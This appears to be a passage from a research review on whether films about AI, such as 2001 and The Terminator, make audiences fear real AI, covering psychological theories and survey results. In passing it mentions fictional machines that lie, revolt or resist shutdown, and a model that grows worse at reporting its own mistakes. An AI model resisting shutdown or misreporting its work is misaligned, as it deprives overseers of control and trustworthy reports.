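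Software can analyze more novels than a panel of experts can. Beentjes (2023), in *Navigating AI Portrayal in Speculative Fiction (1950-2015)*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, used one list of words associated with helpfulness and another associated with doom, and measured the emotional tone of the language. Such methods can detect that a book describes destruction, but they can't easily show whether a robot causes or prevents it, let alone why.

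### Titles and audiences

Most people have seen only a few of the films in these collections, and they tend to have seen the same few. Suppose ten AI films come out in a year. Nine feature helpful robots and attract a million viewers each, while the tenth features a murderous computer and attracts 30 million. The film about the murderous computer makes up 10% of the titles but 77% of the viewings (30 million of 39 million).

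This could change the real figures in either direction. Peiro and colleagues cite an industry report in which American productions hold 92.5% of the American market and 69% of the European one. American films are the least dystopian in Maynard's corpus, so giving them more weight might make the average viewing less bleak. But the most popular American films may be the bleak ones, and Maynard suspects that a dystopian Hollywood blockbuster has far more influence than a small independent film.

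Some of the most famous AI films leave the machine's motives unexplained, but others don't. Stat Significant measured fame by how often other Wikipedia pages link to a film's page, and its best-known AI films include *Star Wars*, *Alien*, *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator* and *2001*. The two robots most people remember from *Star Wars* are loyal and funny, the robot in *Alien* follows orders, and the replicants in *Blade Runner* want longer lives. Of these five, only *The Terminator* and, just barely, *2001* have a machine with an unexplained motive. Five films are too few for a meaningful percentage, but somebody could know these classics well and still have seen few machines with unexplained motives.

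Some researchers start by choosing popular films. Valdivia Alonso (2026), in *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, selected nine films with at least 200,000 votes on IMDb and linked the dystopian live-action classics among them to pessimism about technology. *AI at war on screen* (2026) also began with highly visible films and narrowed them down to ten, with a rule to stop any one series from dominating. The rule makes the sample more varied, but viewers often watch several films from one series, and a *Terminator* fan may have seen Skynet start the same war several times. IMDb votes also come from people who like rating films, and they may not resemble the general public.

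Surveys offer a more direct measure. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, so about four in five had probably seen at least one. The survey predates ChatGPT, and many of today's young adults were children when it was conducted.

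The question also covers films that explain the AI's motive, so a person who had seen only *I, Robot*, which explains VIKI's, would still be among the four in five. Kelley and colleagues also cite a survey by the firm Blumberg in which 58% of respondents said they got information about AI from films, television and social media. Social media carry news and advertisements as well as fiction, so the share who learned about AI from stories could be much smaller.

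It would be better to study the stories and the audience together. *Visions of AI in Popular Culture* (2023), a Polish report from SWPS University, partly does this by combining a coding of popular works with a survey that separately examines people who learn about AI from science-fiction films and series.

### The missing count of motives

None of these collections has a category for the origin of a machine's goal. Osawa and colleagues came closest, with entries for an AI's makers and for its independence from humans. But the entry for makers covered how many people or organisations had created the AI, and after discussion the researchers decided that neither trait suited a numerical score. They note that stories of revolt give various reasons for it, but that in all of them nobody could foresee the revolt. The audience may still learn the reason afterwards. Other studies had different purposes.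 For example, Molina García, Franco and Tajahuerce Ángel (2024), in *Artificial women in the science fiction film*, examined 83 artificial female characters for sexist stereotypes, and the University of Tsukuba's *Human-AI relationships in fiction* (2026) describes an analysis of how AI characters relate to humans.

Bob Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, has kept a list of several hundred films with AI characters, with brief notes that sometimes mention a cause for the AI's behavior. An accident makes the security robots in *Chopping Mall* (1986) dangerous. In *Saturn 3* (1980), a psychopath trains a robot, which becomes psychopathic too. The note for the low-budget film *The Terminators* (2009) reads "kill all humans, but why unknown". Many other robots on the list are helpful or obedient.

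Counting these notes could give misleading results because Fisher wrote them to describe the films, not to classify motives, and he may not have mentioned every cause. Some of the causes he gives may also come from outside the film. His entry for the 1968 film of *2001* says that HAL suffers from an "instruction conflict", which is the explanation in Clarke's novel and in *2010*. The 1968 film never explains HAL's motive, but a count based on the notes would record it as explained. Wikipedia summaries could cause the same error, or leave out an explanation that takes up only one line of dialogue.

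Machines that go mad are also hard to classify. Fisher (2002) suggests that films use them because the public understands insanity more easily than the technical reasons for a computer's failures. A film that shows what drove the machine mad, as *Saturn 3* does, explains its motive. But if a character merely says that the computer has gone mad, the audience still doesn't know where its goal came from.

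Counting villains does not show how many fictional artificial minds have unexplained motives, because a story may explain a villain's motives or leave a friendly machine's unexplained. The true share could be well below the newsletter's 50% or, in principle, above it.

To find out, at least two people would have to watch each film and answer the two questions separately. The percentage of films on which they agreed would overstate their reliability, because they would often agree by chance. Suppose each of them marks 20 of 100 films as having an unexplained motive. If they had picked those films at random, they would still agree on about 68 of the 100, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 90, they exceed chance by 22 films out of a possible 32, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts who worked with Osawa and colleagues reached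 0.86, but they were judging traits such as whether an AI looks human, which are much easier to agree on than whether Ava's indifference to Caleb is a separate goal.

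## How a story could change beliefs about real machines

Researchers have several theories about how *2001* could change what viewers expect of real computers. They disagree about whether the change takes years of viewing or one good story, and about whether viewers have to forget that the story was invented. Researchers did not develop these theories to explain fear of AI, and some of them fit it badly.

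### Years of viewing

*Cultivation* is the theory that long, repeated exposure to media moves people's picture of the world towards what the media show. George Gerbner and Larry Gross set it out in *Living with Television* (1976), arguing that television was likely to be "the chief source of repetitive and ritualized symbol systems" (quoted in Banks, 2020, *Optimus Primed*). In this theory, individual plots hardly matter because television repeats much the same picture of life across programmes. Heavy viewers see more of that picture than light viewers do, and their beliefs slowly drift towards it.

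Gerbner and Gross tested whether viewers' beliefs drifted toward what they saw on television. They asked questions with one answer close to the facts and another closer to television, such as whether 1% or 5% of working men had jobs in law enforcement. The true figure was about 1%, but television was full of policemen, and heavy viewers were more likely than light viewers to choose 5%.

Early cultivation researchers did not distinguish between kinds of television programme. Robert Hawkins and Suzanne Pingree did so in *Some Processes in the Cultivation Effect* (1980), and later researchers developed this approach into *genre-specific cultivation*. On this theory, a person who watches police dramas every night should acquire different beliefs from one who watches comedies for just as long, and people who watch a lot of science fiction should come to expect real machines to behave like fictional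 ones.

It is less obvious that cultivation would make viewers afraid. If about half of the AI characters in films are villains, as the newsletter count suggests, a frequent viewer has also seen many helpful robots and should come to expect some of each. Cultivation would teach fear only if hostile machines dominated what people watch. It should also work best on people who have never dealt with real AI, so its effect should shrink as more of them use AI at work.

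Researchers also can't check beliefs about a machine revolt against a known figure, as Gerbner and Gross could when they looked up how many men worked in law enforcement. A survey can therefore show that heavy viewers worry more than light viewers, but not whether they worry too much.

The main objection is that something else may explain both the viewing and the belief. When Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed Toronto in 1979, people who watched more television were more afraid of crime. But they also tended to live in more dangerous districts, and the overall relation disappeared once the researchers accounted for the local crime rate. Science-fiction fans also differ from other people in many ways.

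### Getting lost in a story

A single absorbing story might be enough to change a reader's beliefs. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock called this absorption *narrative transportation* in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (2000). Transported readers picture the events, feel for the characters and stop noticing their surroundings. They aren't looking for flaws in the story's reasoning, partly because the story doesn't seem to be an argument. Afterwards, they may keep some of the beliefs it implied.

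In the first of four experiments, 97 students read a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. They then rated how absorbed they had been and answered questions about the world. The more absorbed they were, the more they agreed with beliefs that fit the story, for example that psychiatric patients should have less freedom. Across the experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

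However, nobody controlled how absorbed those 97 students became, so perhaps the ones who were already afraid of psychiatric patients found the story more gripping. Green and Brock addressed this in their last experiment, with 258 participants, by giving some readers instructions that made it harder to become absorbed. Those readers' beliefs changed less, which suggests that absorption helps to change beliefs.

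Kurt Braddock and James Price Dillard (2016) combined the results of many such studies in *Meta-analytic Evidence for the Persuasive Effect of Narratives*. The average correlation between receiving a story and holding the beliefs it favoured was 0.17, from 37 results covering 7,376 people. For attitudes it was 0.19. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.35, so the average person who got the story would be more convinced than about 64% of those who didn't. This is a modest but not negligible effect for a single story. It may not apply to a thriller that someone saw in 1984, because researchers often use stories written to persuade, such as health messages, and question people soon afterwards.

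If transportation explains how films change attitudes to AI, a gripping film should change more minds than a dull one with the same plot. Someone bored by *2001* should leave the cinema with the same attitudes as before. But transportation doesn't determine the direction of the change. A viewer absorbed in *Ex Machina* may side with Ava against the man who locked her up, and come out more worried about how people will treat machines.

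The story about the mall also features a psychiatric patient, and readers already have opinions about real psychiatric patients. The implications of *2001* for beliefs about present-day chatbots are less clear. A viewer could conclude that computers are dangerous or that secrecy is.

### Remembering the claim and forgetting the film

People also pick up factual claims from fiction, including false ones. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Andrew Butler and colleagues gave students accurate texts about historical events and showed them clips from popular films that contradicted parts of the texts. A week later, students often answered questions about the texts with the films' mistakes. Warning them about the specific mistake beforehand greatly reduced these errors.

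This probably happens because people remember a claim longer than they remember where they heard it. A viewer hears a claim in a film, stores it with everything else they know about the subject, and later recalls it without remembering that it came from the film.

Some parts of a story are more likely than others to change beliefs about the real world. In *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991), Richard Gerrig and Deborah Prentice distinguished details that belong to the fictional world from general claims that could hold anywhere, and found that readers kept the details more separate from what they knew about the real world. On that account, films should not lead anyone to believe that a computer once killed Frank Poole, but they might lead people to believe that a sufficiently advanced computer has feelings, or that machines become conscious at a particular moment, because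 films present these as facts about how computers work.

The mechanism therefore explains misconceptions about AI well but fear of a revolt poorly. The revolt is usually the plot, and people remember the plot as fiction. For example, someone who says that AI will end "like *The Terminator*" clearly remembers where the idea came from.

### What comes to mind first

Knowing that an example is fictional may not stop it from affecting a judgement. In *Availability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in the third position, but words are easier to search by their first letter, and 105 people chose the first position for most of them.

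An AI revolt has never happened, so there are no real examples to count, but imagined ones can have a similar effect. Shortly before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll (1978) asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Those who had imagined a Carter victory then thought it more likely than the others did. Anyone who has seen *The Terminator* can easily imagine a war with machines because the film shows one, but most people would find it hard to picture a model that slowly becomes worse at reporting its own mistakes, even if that were the greater danger.

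Banks describes how repetition could strengthen this. She treats a *mental model*, a person's working idea of what a thing is and how it behaves, as a network of linked ideas. If someone has repeatedly seen silver, humanlike robots commit violence in films, "silver", "humanlike" and "violent" become linked. When that person meets a real silver robot, its appearance activates the link, and they may expect violence from a machine that has done nothing threatening. If so, real machines that look like film robots should cause more alarm than those that don't, such as a spreadsheet with a language model inside it.

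People can discount an example when they notice where it came from. L. J. Shrum, Robert Wyer and Thomas O'Guinn (1998) found that heavy television viewers gave higher estimates of things like crime than light viewers did, but the gap disappeared when the researchers drew attention to television before asking. Questions about machines taking over may remind people of films even if the researcher doesn't mention them. Some respondents may even lower their estimates because they think such things happen only in films.

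### Fiction as a substitute for experience

Most citizens, and quite a few officials, have no direct experience of the international events they must judge. In *Synthetic Experiences* (2017), the international relations scholars J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave argue that stories give them a substitute, which they call *synthetic experience*. A reader follows a war from inside the control room, forms impressions of how such a war unfolds, and later draws on them much as a veteran draws on memories. One of their examples is the work of the thriller writer Tom Clancy. Ronald Reagan recommended Clancy's novel *Red Storm Rising*, about a Soviet attack on western Europe, to Margaret Thatcher as a guide to Soviet intentions.

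An available example makes an event seem more likely, but synthetic experience also gives a person a sense of how the event would go and what to do about it. A minister who has absorbed *Colossus* might insist that no single computer control the missiles. Reagan's question to his military leaders about *WarGames* fits this idea quite well. The effect should be strongest for realistic stories about situations that nobody has lived through, and a machine beyond human control seems to be such a situation.

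However, it is hard to tell whether a story formed a politician's view or just illustrated it well. Reagan distrusted the Soviet Union long before Clancy published anything. People have also seen many stories with incompatible lessons, and the theory doesn't predict which one they will draw on. The minister could instead remember the loyal robots in *Star Wars*.

### Why people see minds in machines

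All these mechanisms apply to Ash as much as to Skynet. A robot that kills on its owners' orders can be just as vivid, absorbing and often repeated as one that kills for no known reason. If an unexplained motive has an effect of its own, that effect must come from how people react to behaviour they can't explain.

The philosopher David Hume suggested in 1757 that people who are anxious about the future and ignorant of causes attribute thought, reason and passion to those unknown causes. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) quote him at length in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*. Hume was explaining religion, but *Making meaning by seeing human* applies his remark more generally to anthropomorphism, the habit of treating nonhuman things as if they had human characteristics.

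Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo turned the idea into a psychological theory in *On seeing human* (2007). They argue that how strongly people anthropomorphise a thing depends on whether knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, whether they want company, and whether they want to understand what the thing is doing. The last of these matters most for unexplained motives. When a machine does something unexpected, its user wants to know what it will do next. Most people know far more about people than about circuits, so they ask what the machine wants. This is *mind attribution*, judging that a thing has intentions, thoughts or feelings.

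Explaining something by a purpose may also take less effort. According to *Causes and consequences of mind perception*, adults whose attention is occupied are more likely to explain natural events by a purpose, such as saying that the sun shines in order to nurture life, because they can't work out a more elaborate cause. A film audience trying to follow the plot may be in a similar position.

### Experiments with unpredictable gadgets

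Waytz and colleagues first studied how students saw their own computers. Among 49 students, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to feel that the computer had a mind of its own (r = 0.52). Among another 63, those whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to feel that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (r = 0.34). These correlations don't show that malfunctions caused the feelings, because students who know little about computers might have both more trouble with them and more fanciful ideas about them.

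The experiments that followed kept the machine the same. In one, people read about 30 robotic gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some read that owners could program Clocky to either run away or jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that Clocky would do one or the other, and that owners couldn't choose which. Everyone then rated the extent to which each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. Another group answered a shorter version of the question in a brain scanner.

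Visitors to a Chicago museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. Its answers were random. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes, which made the robot hard to predict, while others got eight of one answer and two of the other. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the robot's behaviour the same and varied the viewers' motivation. Everyone watched videos that cut off before a robot called R1 had completed its action, but only some viewers had to predict what it would do, and they earned a dollar for each correct answer.

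| Experiment | People | Scale | Average mind rating | Average in comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable gadgets | 32 | 1 to 7 | 2.02 | 1.69 |
| The same, in a brain scanner | 23 | 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 1.58 |
| Asimo with evenly mixed answers | 55 | 1 to 5 | 1.87 | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) |
| R1, with payment for predictions | 63 | 1 to 7 | 2.20 | 1.65 |

The ratings rose every time, though the difference between the Asimo with evenly mixed answers and the one that mostly answered yes could be due to chance. The brain scans suggest that people meant what they said. Only one region responded more to the unpredictable gadgets, and people also use it when they think about other people's minds, though it has other functions. When the researchers asked 39 other people, 24 said that predictable movement was more typical of a human, which is evidence against the idea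 that random behaviour simply reminds people of human beings.

Most of the ratings are nevertheless close to the bottom of the scale. An average of 2.02, where 1 means "not at all", does not show that people believed the alarm clock had hidden plans. These studies also didn't measure fear. People did find the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, as one would expect with unreliable devices.

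A missing motive also differs from randomness. Clocky does one of two things without any pattern, but HAL carries out its plan competently and leaves the audience wondering why it has one. The theory should apply to both, since in each case the observer wants an explanation and lacks one, but the experiments cover only randomness. HAL also talks, plays chess and claims to feel afraid, so an audience will already rate it at the top of the scale for having a mind, and a missing motive can't add much to that rating.

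### Whether a machine with a mind is frightening

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) tested whether people find a mind in a machine unsettling. The title adapts the *uncanny valley*, an older idea that robots become more likeable as they look more human, until they look almost human and become eerie. Stein and Ohler kept the appearance the same and changed only what people believed about the mind behind it.

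Researchers showed 92 people the same virtual reality scene, a short conversation between a man and a woman in a square. As ZME Science's *The uncanny valley of the mind* recounts, the characters complain about the heat, the woman says she is frustrated at having so little free time and annoyed with a late friend, and the man sympathises. Some participants believed people controlled the characters, and others believed computers did. Within each half, some believed the conversation was scripted and others that it was spontaneous. Those who thought they were watching computers talk spontaneously found the scene eerier than the other three groups did. The groups did not differ significantly in how humanlike or attractive they found the characters, so the difference in eeriness seems to have come from what participants believed about the characters' minds.

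The characters' feelings or their independence could have unsettled these viewers. Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020) separated the two with written descriptions of robots. Readers found a robot that could feel eerier than one that could plan and control itself, and found both eerier than a robot that was only a tool. Grundke, Appel and Stein (2024), in *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities*, calculated a large standardised difference of 1.08 between the feeling robot and the tool in one of these experiments. At that size, the average eeriness rating for the feeling robot would be higher than 86% of the ratings for the tool. This is hard to reconcile with a theory about motives, because having a goal is closer to planning, the ability that produced the weaker reaction. These results suggest that AM, which hates its prisoners, should be eerier than a machine that calmly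 pursues an aim nobody understands.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2011) cites earlier work in which people attributed more mind to those they liked. Grundke and colleagues cite studies in which a moderate amount of mind made machines seem more trustworthy or more useful. In their own two experiments, with 391 and 617 people, giving a robot a mind increased aversion more among people who already disliked robots and less among those who enjoyed technology. A film could therefore frighten people who were already uneasy and leave enthusiasts wanting a machine like HAL. Appearance may also matter more than mind. Ratajczyk varied both in virtual reality, in a part of his dissertation titled "Matter Over Mind".

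### Whether an independent machine seems harder to control

Feeling uneasy about a machine is different from thinking it dangerous. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) studied a situation closer to loss of control. They showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. The first group saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, safety, resources and human identity. They also had a more negative attitude to robots and were more opposed to research on them.

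The reaction spread from the robots in the video to robots in general, and the claim about HAL requires a similar step. But the viewers believed they were watching real robots, whose disobedience would be evidence about what robots can do. HAL's disobedience isn't evidence of that kind, because it was invented for a screenplay. The description also combined autonomy with disobedience and gave the robots no particular goal, so the study can't show how people would react to a robot that disobeyed for a reason they understood.

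Viewers might also dislike autonomous machines because they threaten what makes humans special, a concern that has little to do with control. Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten, in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, argue that robots too similar to people seem to pose this threat. Liebold, Ohler and Stein (2019), in *Stay back, clever thing!*, connect aversion to autonomous technology with both concerns. Złotowski and colleagues also measured both, and the threat to jobs, safety and resources often accounted for more of the negative reaction than the threat to human identity. This suggests a practical fear, though not necessarily fear of a revolt, since the same measure includes jobs.

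Whether people should fear what they can't directly control is a separate question. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) argue in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* that a lack of direct control is not in principle a reason to fear a machine. Passengers don't control the aircraft either, and the sensible question is what people can safely delegate.

### The hypothesis about missing motives

These findings suggest how an unexplained motive might frighten people:

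1. The audience sees a machine pursue a goal and can't tell where the goal came from.
2. Lacking a cause, people credit the machine with more of a mind of its own.
3. A machine with a mind of its own seems harder to control.
4. Because it seems harder to control, it is more frightening.
5. Some of that fear attaches to real AI.

The hypothesis is that people who see a version of a story that leaves the machine's motive unexplained should attribute more mind to the machine, think it harder to control and fear it more than people who see a version that explains the motive. Afterwards, they should also fear real AI more. Showing that *The Terminator* frightens people would not be enough to support this, because a Terminator with a clearly explained motive would also be frightening.

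The step from mind to control is the weakest. In their last experiment, Waytz and colleagues had 42 people watch videos of a dog, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. Each person treated two of these as if they were human and described the other two objectively. People felt that they understood and could predict the two they had treated as human better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If seeing a mind in a machine makes it seem more predictable, guessing what HAL wants could reassure an audience. For example, viewers who decide that HAL is afraid of dying may feel they can predict how it will react to the threat of being switched off.

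People can predict a hungry tiger's behavior fairly well without being able to control it. Similarly, the hypothesis can survive this result if audiences conclude that they understand what the machine wants but can't stop it. The experiment does mean, however, that one can't simply assume that a machine's mystery leads people to see a mind in it, and that seeing a mind then makes them afraid.

Long chains also produce small effects. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that leaving out the explanation raises mind attribution by 0.3 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of mind attribution raises the sense of uncontrollability by 0.3, and that each standard deviation of uncontrollability raises fear by 0.3. The effect on fear of the machine in the story would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027 standard deviations, and changing beliefs about real AI would take a further step.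 To have an 80% chance of detecting even the effect on fear of the fictional machine, researchers would need more than 20,000 people in each group. A missing motive might also frighten people directly, without any thoughts about minds. But if the chain were the only route, every link would have to be strong to affect audiences noticeably.

The hypothesis may also have consequences for whom people blame. Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo note that seeing something as humanlike affects whether people hold it accountable for its actions. Viewers who see HAL as a mind with its own purposes may blame HAL, while viewers who know that HAL was ordered to lie would blame the officials who gave the order. The two groups might want different laws even if they were equally afraid.

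### The opposite prediction

A story that doesn't explain why its machine acts as it does might instead teach people nothing they can use. To apply one case to another, a person has to know what the two have in common. Someone who has read Clarke's novel can ask whether a real system has conflicting instructions, or whether its operators have told it to hide something. The Skynet of 1984 just "got smart", so the only question it suggests about a real computer is whether it is smart.

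The audience of an unexplained story may leave with a fear of HAL but no new belief about computers in general. Research on analogies gives this some support. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gave people a story about a general who splits up his army to capture a fortress, and then a medical problem with the same solution, in which weak rays must meet at a tumour from several directions. Many failed to use the story until the researchers suggested that it might help. If people overlook a parallel designed for them, they may well miss one between a real system and a film that never explained its machine.

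A good reply is that an explanation limits the danger to machines that share the cause, and without one there is no such limit. Someone stung by an unknown insect may avoid all insects, while someone who knows it was a wasp can avoid only wasps. Similarly, a viewer who knows that HAL broke down because it was ordered to lie can feel safe around a computer with no secrets, but a viewer who doesn't know what went wrong might distrust every computer. The disagreement is therefore about whether people generalise widely from a case they don't understand or don't generalise from it at all.

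Explaining a machine's motives doesn't always make the danger seem limited to that machine. If a film's computer resisted shutdown because staying on helps with almost any goal, the explanation would apply to far more machines than the one on screen. An attentive viewer could leave more worried than if the motive had gone unexplained. The hypothesis about missing motives is therefore most plausible when the alternative is an explanation like Clarke's, which involves a particular, avoidable mistake.

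*2001* would suit an experiment on this, because the 1965 draft contains a scene in which Simonson explains HAL's breakdown. Researchers could film that scene, show the finished film with it to half of a large group and without it to the other half, and then ask separately about HAL and about real AI. If unexplained motives frighten people as the hypothesis describes, viewers who didn't see the scene should be more afraid of both. If a story that doesn't explain the cause teaches nothing usable, those viewers might still be more afraid of HAL, but their views of real AI should barely change, and viewers who saw the scene should be better at saying what could go wrong with a real system.

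## Whether people who watch more science fiction fear AI more

Surveys give only weak support to the idea that films teach people to fear intelligent machines. If they did, people who have seen many such films should be more afraid than people who have seen few. In most surveys, though, frequent viewers of science fiction like robots and AI about as much as other people do, or slightly more. One survey found that people who remembered more robot villains were more likely to expect robots to turn on humans, but they were not noticeably more anxious about robots in general.

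A survey about robots is only indirect evidence about attitudes to AI, since someone may welcome a robot that washes the dishes but distrust a program that decides who gets a loan. Most of the surveys also measured something closer to general favourability than to fear of loss of control.

### Surveys about robots

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen. About half of the films, such as *Wall-E*, portray their robots favourably, and the rest, such as *The Terminator* and *2001*, portray them unfavourably. Participants also completed an 11-item scale of negative attitudes to dealing with robots, robots' influence on society and robots with emotions. The more of the films people had seen, the less negative their attitudes were (r = −0.28). The number of films seen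 accounted for about 8% of the variation in attitudes, with no controls for age, education or anything else.

Riek and colleagues then analysed all twelve films together. People who had seen *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* or *Wall-E* were slightly more positive about robots, but seeing any of the other films, including *The Terminator* and *2001*, had no detectable relation to attitudes. This is evidence against the claim about HAL, but the survey wasn't a strong test of it. If nearly everyone had seen *The Terminator*, there would have been too few people left for comparison. A single total score could also hide a fear of revolt in someone who would happily chat with a robot.

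The sample was unusual too. Of the 287 participants, 132 answered at a "Secret Cinema" event in London that showed *Blade Runner*. People buy tickets to these events without knowing which film they will see, dress up, and explore a warehouse full of sets and actors before the screening. The other 155 answered online. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology.

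Horstmann and Krämer (2019), in *Great Expectations?*, came closer to measuring fear of loss of control. They asked 433 people, mostly young and well educated, which of 25 robot characters from 16 films and series they remembered, and how negative or positive each one seemed. They used these ratings to identify nine villains, including HAL, two Terminators and Ultron, and eight friendly robots, including R2-D2 and Wall-E. The average participant remembered about three of the villains and four of the friendly robots.

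The study measured two kinds of fear. Twelve questions covered common science-fiction scenarios, with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans." A separate scale measured general anxiety about humanlike robots. The analysis controlled for the number of friendly robots people remembered, how often they had met real robots or watched reports about them, their enthusiasm for technology, and how capable they felt using it.

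People who remembered more villains had more negative expectations, by 0.08 points on a five-point scale for each additional villain. Someone who remembered all nine would therefore score about 0.7 points higher than an otherwise similar person who remembered none. That is a fairly large difference, but most people were not at either extreme. Memory of villains, memory of friendly robots, reports and contact with real robots together accounted for only 5% of the variation in expectations. Remembering villains had no detectable relation to general anxiety, which was most strongly related to enthusiasm for technology.

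This pattern fits the idea that people learn a specific fear from films, not a general dislike of robots. It would also appear if people who already expected a revolt remembered the villains better. Question order may have contributed, because everyone answered questions about film robots before saying whether real robots would rebel. Horstmann and Krämer first tried a more elaborate model of how these fears arise and rejected it because it didn't fit the data. The same relation would need to appear in another sample before anyone relied on it.

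Banks asked 410 American adults what a robot is, what it looks like and how it works. They then named as many robot characters as they could, up to three each from print, screen and interactive media, and watched a video of a real humanoid robot called Ray. The number of characters they named was not related to how they described robots or how they judged Ray. However, the published statistics imply that these two tests included only 49 people. In the test of the descriptions, six features of what people wrote accounted for 13.5% of the variation in the number of characters named. With 49 people, six unrelated features would account for about 12.5% on average by chance, so the test could have detected only a strong relation.

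The descriptions are more informative. They centered on the words "tasks", "programmed", "human", "perform" and "machine". None of the 25 most common keywords concerned violence or rebellion, although the Terminator was among the screen characters people named most often. People can evidently remember a killer robot and still describe real robots as machines that carry out programmed tasks. But Banks didn't ask what might go wrong with a robot, so people who described robots this way may still be afraid of them.

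How people felt about the characters mattered slightly more than how many they remembered. Those who thought the characters were good and sympathised with them were more likely to trust Ray and to accept an invitation to work with it, though the two sets of ratings shared only about 7% of their variation. Perhaps some people simply like robots, whether real or fictional.

### Surveys about AI

The most informative survey about AI is by Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Respondents said how often they watched science-fiction shows and films, choosing one of four answers from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. They also said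 how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research and banning AI. Brewer and colleagues reversed the answers on a ban and averaged all three into a score from 0 to 4.

The study compared viewers with non-viewers who were similar in factors such as age, sex, education, income, politics, religious attendance, total television viewing, trust in scientific authority and how closely they followed technology news. After these adjustments, each step up in science-fiction viewing was associated with 0.04 points more support for AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

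The second interview allowed Brewer and colleagues to run a better test, which was whether frequent viewers had changed their minds more than other people who started with the same attitude. Each step up in viewing went with a change of +0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.06 either way. Over the three steps from the least to the most frequent viewers, the true difference is probably between a loss of 0.12 points and a gain of 0.24, so a large shift against AI among frequent viewers during those months is unlikely. But the method can't detect an effect that was complete before the first interview. For example, someone who had distrusted computers since seeing *The Terminator* at twelve would show no change in 2020.

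These figures also measure support for AI, not fear of it. Brewer and colleagues came closest to measuring fear with an open question about what first came to mind when people thought of AI. They sorted the answers partly by *frame*, a way of presenting a subject that emphasizes some aspects of it and so suggests how to judge it. A "Pandora's box" frame presents a technology as dangerous or out of control, and a "social progress" frame presents it as a way to improve life.

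| What came to mind | Share of respondents | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology in general | 48% | Robots, computers |
| Pandora's box | 13% | Takeover or the end of the world, surveillance, job losses |
| Science fiction | 11% | *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* |
| Specific products and uses | 9% | Alexa, Siri |
| Social progress | 9% | Being helpful, a better future |

Fiction was more prominent here than in *Scary Robots*, where 14 of 622 people mentioned it. This may be because people think of images more readily when asked for their first thought than when asked for a description. Even so, only 35 of the 1,936 respondents mentioned *The Terminator* or Skynet, and 10 mentioned HAL or *2001*. Fifty-six, or about 3%, mentioned a takeover or the end of the world.

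Frequent viewers were more likely to mention a work of science fiction, but not detectably more likely to describe AI as a Pandora's box or as social progress. People who mentioned fiction were no more or less supportive of AI than others. A film can therefore be the first thing someone thinks of without having much to do with their opinion. However, many answers were only a word or two long, and someone who wrote "Terminator" may have meant it as a warning.

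Brewer and colleagues also found that, among people who regularly followed technology news, science-fiction fans were more supportive of AI than non-viewers (2.89 against 2.30). But fans who regularly talked about technology were much less supportive than fans who never did (1.77 against 2.65). Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news coverage of AI made menacing films look exaggerated, while people may have focused on the menacing films in conversation because they are more dramatic.

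If so, the overall result near zero could come from two opposite effects cancelling out. However, the published coefficients give these figures only when the other habit is set to its lowest level. The score of 1.77 is for a fan who talks about technology nearly every day but hardly ever follows news about it, and there can't be many such people. For a fan who does both nearly every day, the coefficients imply only about 0.2 points less support than for a non-viewer with the same habits. Together, all the combinations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes.

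In a survey of 1,900 Americans described on a University of Delaware press page, 67% of frequent science-fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch the genre. This seems to differ from the 2022 paper's result, but the survey is almost certainly the same one, so treating the two publications as separate evidence would count the same people twice. The dates, panel and funder match the paper's first round of interviews, as do two of the researchers, Paul Brewer and David Wilson. The press page doesn't adjust the gap for other differences between viewers and non-viewers, and it uses one question about developing AI instead of the three-question score.

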